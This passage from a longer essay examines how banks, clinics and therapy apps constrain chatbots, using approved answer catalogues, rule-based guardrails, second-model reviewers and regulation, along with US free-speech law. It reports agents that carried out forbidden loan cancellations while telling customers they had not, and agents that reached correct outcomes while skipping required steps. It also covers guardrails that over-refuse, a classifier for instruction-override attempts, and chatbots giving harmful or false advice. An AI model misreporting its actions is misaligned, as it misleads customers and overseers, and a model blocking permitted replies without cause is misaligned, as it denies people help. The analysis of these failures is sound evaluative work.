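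Doctors took about 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions themselves and about 34 seconds with the chatbot, including typing. A doctor who used some of the time saved to read the neighbouring lines would still finish sooner.

### Erica's 700 responses

Chatbots, including scripted therapy chatbots, were selecting prewritten responses before today's language models existed. One of the largest chatbots of this kind is Erica, a virtual assistant that Bank of America launched in 2018. According to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), Erica answers from a library of more than 700 responses and averages over 58 million interactions a month.

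American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* explains that Erica uses older language-processing software to match each request to an "intent", which is an approved answer or a fixed series of actions. If a customer types that he wants to send Jorge $20 for lunch, Erica finds Jorge in his contacts, fills in a payment form and asks him to confirm the details, in case he has two contacts named Jorge. When a customer types a question, Erica often displays a list of common questions and lets him pick one, so he can reject a bad match.

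Keeping 700 responses usable takes constant work. The bank reports more than 75,000 updates since the launch, or roughly 30 a day, though that total includes both changes to the answers and changes to how Erica interprets questions. The team includes linguists and legal, risk and compliance staff. A related tool for the bank's financial advisers, Ask Merrill, has about 10,000 answers, which staff review every year and update more often when needed. This schedule limits how long an outdated answer stays in use, much as updates do for a drug label.

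Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told American Banker that even a language model that avoids inventing content 98% of the time isn't good enough. "Can I be wrong 2% in telling a customer something?" he asked, and answered no. His concern about invented answers is fair, but it doesn't establish that selecting approved answers is more accurate overall, because Erica can also misunderstand a customer and send the wrong one. Bank of America says that more than 98% of users find the information they need, which leaves up to 2% who don't. That figure doesn't distinguish users who found no answer from users who received a false one, which is usually more harmful.

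The bank does use generative AI where an employee can check the result. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that in July the bank added generative features to a tool that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use during calls. The tool summarises why the customer is calling and suggests what to do next, and the representative decides what to say.

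A few hundred responses can cover much of everyday banking because customers keep asking for the same things, such as an account number or a new card. When no approved response fits, Bank of America's assistant, Erica, offers related topics or a conversation with a person. Medical questions are harder to match to approved responses because a routine question can come from someone in an emergency.

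### A true answer that misses the emergency

A woman who takes a blood thinner writes to her clinic's chatbot: "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner? I slipped on the stairs this morning and hit my head, and now it's throbbing." The catalogue has an entry on exactly this combination:

> Ibuprofen can increase your risk of bleeding while you take a blood thinner. Do not take it unless your doctor tells you to. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for pain.

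The warning is true, a pharmacist approved it, and it answers her question, but it could lead to her death. A blow to the head can cause bleeding inside the skull, and a blood thinner makes that bleeding more likely and harder to stop. Her throbbing headache may be an early sign of it, so she needs emergency care at once. Instead, she takes paracetamol, feels a little better and goes to bed.

The clinic needs another entry: "You take a blood thinner and have hit your head. Go to an emergency department now, even if you feel well." But the system also has to choose it over the ibuprofen warning, which matches her question almost word for word. Software that ranks entries by their similarity to the question will probably rank the ibuprofen warning higher. If the model can select several entries, as the debt-collection agent can, it could send both. She might read only the first, so the emergency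 entry has to come first.

It would be safer to make the emergency check a separate step. Before the system answers anything, a model reads the message only for signs of danger, such as a head injury, chest pain or an overdose. If it finds one, the software sends the emergency entry and holds back the rest. This will cause false alarms, such as when a man writes that he has been "banging my head against a wall" to get his blood thinner refilled. The system could first ask a doubtful case like his, "Have you hit your head in the last few days?", but it should send the emergency entry without waiting for a reply when the message is clear, as the woman's is.

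The case is harder if she leaves out the fall and asks only, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? I'm on a blood thinner." No system can account for the fall without being told about it. A good pharmacist would ask how the headache started, so the catalogue needs questions as well as answers, and someone must decide which questions come before which answers. The clinic is then writing a procedure much like the debt collector's and can make the same kinds of mistake.

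The clinic may never discover the problem if its staff write the test questions from the catalogue. They will ask whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, receive the interaction warning and mark it correct. The simulated borrowers in the Thai study were similarly limited because they did only what the procedure provided for. Better test cases would come from real messages, especially those staff had to answer themselves, and from emergency doctors who have never seen the catalogue.

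### Errors over a whole call

The ibuprofen question takes one turn, but a debt-collection call takes many, and the agent can choose wrongly at each of them. The calculation is the same as for the 30-field radiology report. If the agent is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a call of 12 turns is

1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.114

About 11% of its calls will therefore contain at least one wrong sentence. To reduce that to 1%, the lender would need an agent that chooses wrongly about once in 1,200 turns.

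In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that mistakes a borrower's husband for the borrower may keep choosing the wrong sentences for the rest of the call. With an average error rate of 1% per turn, the share of 12-turn calls with an error can't exceed 12%, and it falls to 1% if every faulty call is wrong on every turn. The 11% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case. But a call in which the agent has misidentified the listener is more dangerous for the lender than a dozen calls with one clumsy sentence each.

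Some errors are also easier to correct than others. If the agent gives a borrower the due date when she asked for the balance, she can ask again, but nobody can undo telling her husband about the debt. A lender should therefore measure errors separately for the sentences that can do lasting harm, which it can't do if the vendor reports only a single accuracy figure.

Software can prevent some of these errors. In the Thai system, the model can choose from the call's whole catalogue at any turn. The software could instead offer only the sentences that the procedure allows at the current step, so the sentence stating the balance would not be on the list until the caller had passed the identity check. This doesn't help if the husband passes the check by giving his wife's name. And if the software misidentifies the current step, the right sentence may be missing from the list.

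### Prescribing from a closed list

A closed list can also contain treatments. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes for acne. Patients aged 18 or over answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with their phones. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the system calculates a severity score and can prescribe a treatment. It handles only mild to moderate acne and may choose only topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that anyone who needs another kind of drug goes to one of the company's clinicians.

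Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
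| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events.

These targets are a reasonable start, but meeting them wouldn't rule out rare harm. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 200 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 patients, and an 8% chance among 500. The 95% agreement would be much stronger evidence if doctors wrote down their own choice before seeing the system's, because a doctor who sees the system's choice first may accept a treatment she would not have picked herself. The company could also report what the other 5% of cases were about, since a disagreement between two similar creams matters less than mistaking another rash for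 acne.

The list is this pilot's main safeguard. If the system chooses the second-best acne cream, the patient loses a few weeks and may have irritated skin. The list gives less protection against misdiagnosis, because a patient with another condition can still leave with an acne prescription.

The state's contract with the company, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), deals with several problems that other approved language has had. The company can't change the safety protocol until all the parties sign the change. Its terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. Like the SEC's disclaimer on the cover of a prospectus, the agreement states that Utah does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. It also forbids the company to imply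 otherwise in advertising.

Utah's earlier pilot uses a much longer list. Since January 2026, Doctronic's system has been able to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, and doctors review its output for the first 250 patients (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it, and that every refill requires a new decision about the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. State officials say members of the licensing board did help develop the acne pilot.

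The board's medical objection is sound. A drug that was right for a patient in March may be wrong in September because her kidneys have deteriorated or she has started another medicine, while the list of 192 drugs stays the same. But the system should be compared with what clinics actually do. If some clinics renew prescriptions after a glance at the record, a system that asks every patient about new medicines might catch problems they miss. Only a study that follows patients under both approaches could settle this.

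Nolla is also considering offering birth control, and its chief medical adviser would like to treat acne patients from the age of 13. Each change would need its own evidence. Even a perfect record with acne creams would be weak evidence that Nolla could handle contraceptive pills safely, since some of them can cause dangerous blood clots in women with certain medical histories.

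## Models that write freely and are checked against rules

A catalogue can't answer a question that nobody prepared for, so a company can instead let the model write its own sentences and have software check each one against approved rules before anyone sees it. Reviewers then approve a dozen rules instead of hundreds of answers. How well this protects people depends on whether the rules cover the dangerous cases and whether the software applies them correctly.

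### Woebot, scripted and generated

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a negative thought. Its replies came from a script. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, began a two-week trial of a version in which a language model wrote some of them. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe how they randomly gave 81 adults the generative version and 79 the scripted one. Every message to the generative version went through four steps:

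1. A classifier looked for signs that the person intended to harm themselves or somebody else. If it found any, the software offered helplines and kept the message from the language model.
2. Another classifier caught gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the model's instructions, and the chatbot steered the person back to the exercise.
3. The model wrote a reply under instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
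4. Software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words. The model's host, Microsoft, also ran its own filter for content such as hate and self-harm.

| Measure | Generated | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score (maximum 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks (maximum 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems reflected accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
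| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |

The large difference is in how well the chatbot reflected what people told it. Woebot restated each person's problem and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often the person agreed. The test is lenient, since people may say "pretty much" to get on with the conversation, but equally so for both versions. The scripted version probably did worse because it could restate a problem only in terms that its writers had prepared.

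Members of the study team then read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the four rules in the model's instructions, though they disliked four. Three of these were in Spanish, all sent to the same user. The fourth was sent to a user who had written only that they felt "hungover", and it said that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". That could encourage someone with a drinking problem, but the reply passed because it contained no diagnosis or medical advice and was neither offensive nor off-topic.

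The researchers all worked for Woebot Health and assessed their own product's replies. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan to do so. It was too small to establish that the two versions were equally satisfying and, at two weeks, too short to show whether either one helped people recover.

### What zero violations can establish

The calculation used for the hospital's chatbot also gives the highest violation rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of 2,207 independent replies without a violation:

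*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/2207</sup> ≈ 0.00136

The trial is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 0.14%, or one violation in every 740 replies.

Even that figure is optimistic, because the replies came from only 81 people. Whether a violation occurs may depend mostly on who is talking, as when somebody with an eating disorder asks about calories. If so, the trial amounts to 81 tests, and the same calculation allows a rate of up to about 3.6% of users. Woebot's staff had tested the system beforehand with 42 invented characters, but a company can easily omit the kinds of people it hasn't thought about.

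Most trials of generative therapy chatbots monitor safety less closely than this one did. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and judged Woebot's series of checks the most fully described. Few studies tracked adverse events systematically, human oversight was limited, and the documented failures included missed signs of suicidal thinking.

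### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025, having announced the date in April, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The generative version was never generally released. Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the FDA. The FDA's requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the agency had issued no guidance on how to test products built on language models.

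This is the founder's account, and companies also close products for commercial reasons, but Darcy's next project seems to support it. A team of nine stayed on to build something new that would avoid FDA oversight. The agency regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, so a company can often avoid review by claiming less for its product, even though the users may be just as ill.

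### The FDA's advisers on a generative therapist

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical therapy device built on a language model. A doctor would prescribe it to an adult with major depression who has refused to see a therapist (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but no generative AI device for mental health. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that committee members sometimes seemed not to know what to say in response to the agency's questions.

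Committee members saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas or on long waiting lists. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they wanted trials to use a stronger control than a waiting list and to report how often the device missed a danger. They suggested having clinicians oversee its use at first and checking for changes in performance whenever the maker updated the model. They also wanted the label to state that patients were talking to an AI.

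The FDA then asked about selling the device without a prescription. The committee would consider this only for mild depression in people who already had a diagnosis. It thought a device that diagnosed people by itself would be much riskier, because AI systems could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thinking. For patients aged 21 or under, it wanted considerably more evidence even for prescription use.

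The request to count missed dangers matters for any system of rules. A list of forbidden sentences would let through a reply like the clinic's ibuprofen warning, which is harmless in itself but doesn't direct the person to help. The rules therefore also have to require some content.

The committee also heard from Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team had built a generative chatbot called Therabot and reported strong improvements in a randomised trial. During the trial, people checked every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. The trial's safety record wouldn't carry over to a commercial version without those people. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that companies could use FDA authorisation to avoid liability when their products hurt someone. His concern is realistic because federal law already blocks some state lawsuits over medical devices.

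The FDA has since asked for more advice through a discussion paper on generative devices, announced in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The paper isn't guidance and poses 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Meanwhile, a pilot may let some generative devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe, according to *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026). As of late September, the agency's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices still had no generative product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026).

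### Tessa and the bereavement fare

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, replaced its staffed helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. KQED reports that Tessa gave people weight-loss tips, including advice on counting calories, which leads some people into an eating disorder. Users complained and the charity took Tessa offline. Tessa had started as a scripted program, and its vendor told reporters at the time that an upgrade had added generative AI. The charity's reasons for trusting the script did not apply to the upgraded version.

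In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused it.

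In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of that website more than another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the claim might have failed without it. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot's answer may well have come from a script.

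Different checks would have caught these two errors. Advice to count calories is normal on a fitness website, so a check on Tessa had to take the audience into account. The Air Canada answer was polite, on-topic and harmless in tone, and would have passed all four of Woebot's rules. Software could have caught it only by comparing it with the airline's fare policy.

### Turning clinical judgement into rules

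In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (October 2026), Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues tried to build a check that accounts for both the person and the reply. They drafted rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology then corrected and finalised them. This produced a set of four checks.

| When the check applies | What the reply must do | If the reply fails |
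|---|---|---|
| The message signals a crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm | Include 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers | Software replaces the reply with a message that gives crisis resources |
| Distress or difficulty functioning is moderate or worse, or the message signals a crisis | Suggest a licensed professional | Software adds a line suggesting one |
| The reply names a medicine | Give no dose or instruction for taking it | Software replaces the reply |
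| The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating | Give no numerical target and no approval of the behaviour | Software replaces the reply |

To apply these checks, a language model reads the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply and answers 15 factual questions, such as whether the user mentions a lethal method and how distressed they seem. Ordinary software establishes a sixteenth fact by searching the reply for "988" or "911". Fixed code then applies the rules. The crisis check, for example, fires when

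(*severity* = crisis **or** *context* = self-harm) **and not** *crisis number present*

If the model can't determine a fact, the software assumes the more cautious answer. Suppose a student writes, "I can't concentrate this week. Any tips?" and the chatbot suggests shorter study sessions. If the model can't tell how distressed the student is, the software assumes high distress. Because the chatbot's reply doesn't mention a professional, the software adds a line recommending one.

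Because the rules are explicit, the researchers could use a theorem prover to check seven properties of them. They also ran the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts to confirm that each produces exactly one verdict. These checks show that the rules are consistent, but they don't test whether the model identifies the facts correctly. If the model overlooks a mention of pills, the code will correctly apply the rules to a false description of the conversation.

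### Two checkers that seldom agreed

A developer could skip the fact-finding, give a language model the rules and ask for a verdict. Lyu and colleagues tried this with the same model, Llama 3.3, on 294 conversations. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 (35%). The judging model gave identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, so chance didn't cause the disagreements.

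In one group of cases, 65 replies contained a crisis number, but the judging model flagged 55 of them for lacking one. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes for 54. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because only the rule-based system had the result of the text search. But it suggests that a model can answer a narrow question correctly and still get the same point wrong as part of a larger judgement.

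In a sample of 50 harmless messages, the judging model blocked four replies and the rule-based system blocked 22. Measured against the trainees' labels, the judging model also raised fewer false alarms about missing crisis numbers (28% against 48%). Both systems failed to flag two of the 13 replies that should have included a crisis number.

The labels were uncertain. The trainees agreed on whether the crisis check was relevant for 80 of the 94 messages, and for 52 messages the researchers settled at least one disagreement by adopting the more experienced trainee's label. A vendor could truthfully advertise such rules as "written by clinicians" even though one person had decided many of the hard cases.

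The advantage of the explicit rules is that a developer can trace a bad verdict to a particular fact or rule and correct it, which isn't possible with the judging model. Nobody has yet tested whether an independent auditor can use these traces to find mistakes.

### How a narrower definition blocked more replies

Over-refusal is hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose one message in 100 comes from someone in danger, and a guardrail catches 95% of these but flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it will flag 95 from people in danger and 495 from people who are not, so about five in six flagged messages will be false alarms.

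False alarms can also do harm. KQED interviewed a woman whose obsessive-compulsive disorder made her fear that she might one day become suicidal. When she typed the word "suicide" into Woebot, it responded as though she were in immediate danger. She thought this could have made things worse if she had not already been through therapy. Darcy replied that Woebot was not meant for people with her condition. This limit on intended use is much like one in a drug label, but a chatbot can't enforce it without identifying the users who have the condition.

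Lyu and colleagues tested their rules on 500 borderline health prompts from a set designed to measure over-refusal. At least four of seven guardrail models had judged each prompt harmless. The first version of the rules blocked 30 of the replies, or 6%. After the researchers revised the rules with the trainees and reworded the questions that the model answers about each conversation, the new version blocked 80, or 16%.

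Of the 50 additional blocks, 44 came from the reworded questions and only six from the changed rules. One revision had narrowed the definition of acute distress, which should have reduced false alarms. But in 56 conversations the model left the question about acute distress undetermined, in a format the software had to repair. The software then applied its cautious default, treating all 56 as crises and blocking the replies.

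The system usually changed the replies it didn't block. Only 56 of the 500 replies (11%) went out as written. The system added a referral line to 364, nearly always because the model couldn't grade the person's distress or difficulty functioning. People will probably learn to skip this line, as with the bank chatbot's repeated warnings.

The researchers also calculated that the software would have blocked 24 replies if it had ignored undetermined facts. If it had instead sent every conversation with an undetermined fact for human review, people would have had to read 431 of the 500. The trainees saw the drawbacks of the cautious assumption and chose to keep it, which is defensible because a missed crisis can mean a death. But the researchers have no evidence that the assumption catches any crisis the alternatives would miss. They conclude that the system isn't ready for real users.

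The trainees could have read the revised rules carefully and still had no reason to expect 50 extra blocks. Anyone who approves rules should therefore also approve the questions that supply the facts, and retest both after any change in wording.

### A second model checks the first

The tool-use experiments described at the start used deliberately harmful requests, whereas *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested models with bank customers who were ordinary or merely impatient. In a simulated bank, four open-weight models were given an operations manual based largely on EU law and could take actions such as refunding a fee or cancelling a loan. The study varied the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and who checks its work. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored each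 episode from the log of executed actions and the messages sent, counting violations and over-refusals separately.

In one harness, a second copy of the same model checked every proposed action and message against the manual before it took effect. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes. Over-refusals barely changed, from 1.6% to 1.4%, although Huyut had predicted a rise. With the reviewer, the models had to read about 1.8 times as much text.

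The reviewer helped with only some kinds of mistakes. It raised the share of unauthorised-payment cases handled correctly from 69% to 88%, but the share stayed at 67% for cases about the right to cancel a loan within 14 days. The model often miscounted the days, and the reviewer, a second copy of the model, presumably made the same mistake. A principal at a new brokerage firm may likewise share a misunderstanding with an inexperienced colleague, but the firm can at least choose a reviewer with different training.

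A few lines of ordinary code can count 14 days without error, so the bank should use code for that rule. Medical software already divides the work this way. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes UpDoc, a diabetes app whose maker says it is the first FDA-cleared software with a language model that talks to patients. The model holds the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor.

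The choice of harness also affected which model looked safest. One of the four models ranked first with the reviewer but last when it had to search the manual for the relevant part instead of being given the whole text. The differences between models next to each other in the ranking were small enough to be due to chance, so the ranking means little. But a bank that buys a model based on someone else's test results should repeat the test in its own software.

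Huyut used moderately sized models that a bank could run on its own premises, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Stronger models would probably count days better. The manual was also stricter than the law in places, so a violation in the experiment would not always be illegal.

### "I cannot process your withdrawal"

Huyut also found that in 26% of the 287 episodes that contained a violation, the model had carried out a forbidden action and told the customer that it had not.

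In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a loan after the 14-day deadline. The model miscounts the days and processes the cancellation. The customer, following a script, then asks for an exception, and the model replies that the deadline has passed and it can't help. The customer leaves believing the loan is still in place, and may plan around money that the bank now expects back.

The denials were most common in the harness where the model wrote its list of actions and its message in a single reply. In several cases the model corrected the date halfway through the message, but it had already listed the cancellation. This looks more like a problem with the order of the output than an attempt to deceive. A developer could reduce the problem by having the model work out the date before it lists any actions, or by showing it the executed actions before it writes to the customer.

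The 26% figure is approximate. Huyut used two language models to identify the denials and counted only those that both flagged. The share was 41% using only one model's labels. Huyut's own blind check of 100 episodes mostly matched the models' labels. The scripted request for an exception may also have invited a denial, because it assumed that the bank had already refused. Even so, a reader of those conversations would have marked a forbidden action as a proper refusal.

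### Right outcome, missing steps

An inspector who checks only the customer's account will miss other violations. In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. For each of the 840 runs, they assessed whether the model achieved the right result and whether it followed the required steps.

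In one task, a customer reports an error on an account by phone. Under US rules, a bank that requires written confirmation must say so during the call and give the address. A model that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out produces the same record as one that complies. A customer who therefore never sends the letter may later get less protection.

The models got the right result in 582 runs (69%). In 116 of those (14% of all runs) they also followed every required step, so four out of five apparently successful runs broke at least one requirement. In banking, the models got the right result in 94% of runs, and both got the right result and followed every required step in 6%.

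These numbers probably overstate how badly the models behaved. A run failed if it missed any item on its checklist, however minor, and another language model judged most of the items. Expert reviewers agreed with that model's verdict on 88% of the 120 runs they checked, but they were software engineers, not lawyers, and the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judging model. Checks done by fixed code give a firmer lower bound because they don't rely on the judging model. They found violations in nearly a quarter of the runs with the right result (137 of 582).

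### What an inspector would need to read

Regulators of drug advertising, prospectuses and brokers' brochures mostly read text, which makes sense when the text is what can mislead people. An AI agent's text is only part of its conduct, and no single kind of record captures all of it.

| Failure | Conversation | Final state of the account | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misstates a refund policy | Looks helpful | Unchanged | The policy itself |
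| The agent cancels a loan too late and denies it | Looks like a correct refusal | Shows a cancelled loan | The contract date and the log of actions |
| The agent files a dispute without the required notice | Lacks the notice | Looks correct | The rule that requires the notice |
| The agent refuses a refund that the rules allow | Looks firm but proper | Unchanged | The customer's eligibility |

An inspector therefore needs the conversation, the log of actions and the facts of the case side by side. Selecting cases by what the agent did would also help. A sample of cancelled loans will quickly show whether the agent is cancelling the wrong ones, whereas a random sample of conversations will contain many questions about opening hours. The inspector should also sample refusals, because a company penalized only for forbidden actions can avoid penalties by having its agent refuse too much.

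The log has to come from the software that executes the actions. If the model summarizes its own actions, it may repeat the denial it gave the customer. Brokerage firms already have to keep their business messages, and a similar duty could cover every tool call, its result, and the version of the model and rules in use at the time. Such logs would contain health and financial details, so the duty would also need limits on who can see them and for how long.

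Old records can't show how a system would treat a kind of person who hasn't used it yet. At the FDA's meeting, two researchers from MIT proposed that makers of therapy chatbots give independent testers an interface for simulating a crisis. Before the charity closed its helpline, a tester could have posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked Tessa how to lose weight.

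## Who may prescribe the words

A government that wants chatbots to answer safely could forbid certain statements, require others, or insist on approving every statement before anyone hears it. It can have one of these powers without the others. In the United States, the First Amendment limits all three. It protects speech only against the government, so it does not stop a hospital or bank from restricting its own chatbot.

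| Power | Example for Velotensin, the invented blood pressure tablet | How US courts usually treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | The maker may not advertise the tablet for migraine | Allowed if the claim is false or misleading, and hard to justify if it is true |
| Require | The maker must state that the tablet can cause fainting | Allowed if the statement is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome |
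| Approve in advance | The maker may publish nothing about the tablet until an official has read it | Presumed unlawful for most speech, less clearly so for advertising |

### Four cases about sellers and clinics

The leading case on required statements is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but left out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish him for the truthful parts of the advertisement, but could require him to mention the costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the seller's own terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Courts have since disagreed about whether a state may require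 such statements for purposes other than preventing deception.

*United States v. Caronia* (2012) concerned a ban on promoting drugs for unapproved, or off-label, uses. A jury had convicted Alfred Caronia, a drug salesman, of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug after he promoted a narcolepsy drug to doctors for such uses. A federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction two to one, holding that the government cannot prosecute someone merely for truthful off-label promotion. The ruling binds only the courts in that region and does not protect misleading claims. It also left open whether prosecutors may use a salesman's words as evidence of a drug's intended use, which is how the FDA describes most of its off-label enforcement.

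In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), a drug company sought court protection before promoting a new use of its fish-oil drug, Vascepa. The FDA had approved the drug for people with very high levels of certain blood fats, and Amarin wanted to tell doctors about a successful trial in people with somewhat lower levels. A New York trial judge went through the proposed statements and disclosures, settled on wording that was truthful and not misleading, and ruled for the company at a preliminary stage. The judge also warned that new studies could make a fair statement misleading. The case settled in 2016, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The settlement let Amarin submit up to two planned communications a year to the FDA for comment before using them.

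*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the government's power to require statements. California made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which oppose abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion is controversial. California also made unlicensed centres disclose that they were unlicensed. This disclosure was factual, but the Court found the requirement too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement beside it, in as many as 13 languages.

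The majority in *NIFLA* refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. But it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct in ways that affect speech, such as by requiring surgeons to explain the risks of an operation, and it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings. The prescribed breast-density notice is therefore probably constitutional, since it gives a woman factual information about her own mammogram.

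None of these cases involved an official who had to approve everything in advance. Courts call such a system a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional, though the Supreme Court has suggested that the presumption may be weaker for advertising. The FDA must approve a drug's label, but Congress has forbidden it to require prior approval of a drug advertisement's content except in extraordinary circumstances. If the FDA had to approve every sentence from a drug company's chatbot, it would have more control over the chatbot than over the company's television advertisements.

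### Is a model's output speech, and whose?

Those cases all concerned human speakers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025. According to Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025), she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

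Conway ruled narrowly, saying only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualification. Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which gave it a second way to raise the First Amendment later. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

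Garcia argued that words are speech only if a person means to communicate something by them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes how she used an old case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear it talk. The judges in that case refused to consider whether the city had violated Blackie's right to free speech, because a cat is not a person. No employee of Character Technologies chose or read the sentences her son received.

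The company replied that the Constitution protects speech no matter who or what produces it. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), the lawyer Corbin Barthold said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He compared a model to a video camera, as a tool that people use to speak and learn. He also argued that developers express themselves when they decide how a model behaves, such as how strongly it disagrees with a user. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who opened the discussion, was more cautious. She said that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not, and that the hard part is telling them apart.

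The argument from listeners' rights seems the better one, because it doesn't depend on what a model is. If a state banned chatbots from explaining how to register to vote, the ban would harm the people who wanted to know. But the right to receive information has never covered deception by a seller. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who agreed with Barthold about users' rights, added that the First Amendment has always had limits and that courts will have to decide which company in the chain is responsible.

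Whether a model has anything to express matters less when its language is approved in advance. When Erica, Bank of America's assistant, sends a customer one of its 700 responses, people at the bank have written and approved it, so it is ordinary speech by the bank. The question is harder for a model that writes freely, but a bank that uses one to describe its own products is still advertising, so courts could apply *Zauderer* to the bank without settling that question. *Zauderer* is hardest to apply to companion chatbots like the one in Garcia's case, which may sell nothing during the conversation.

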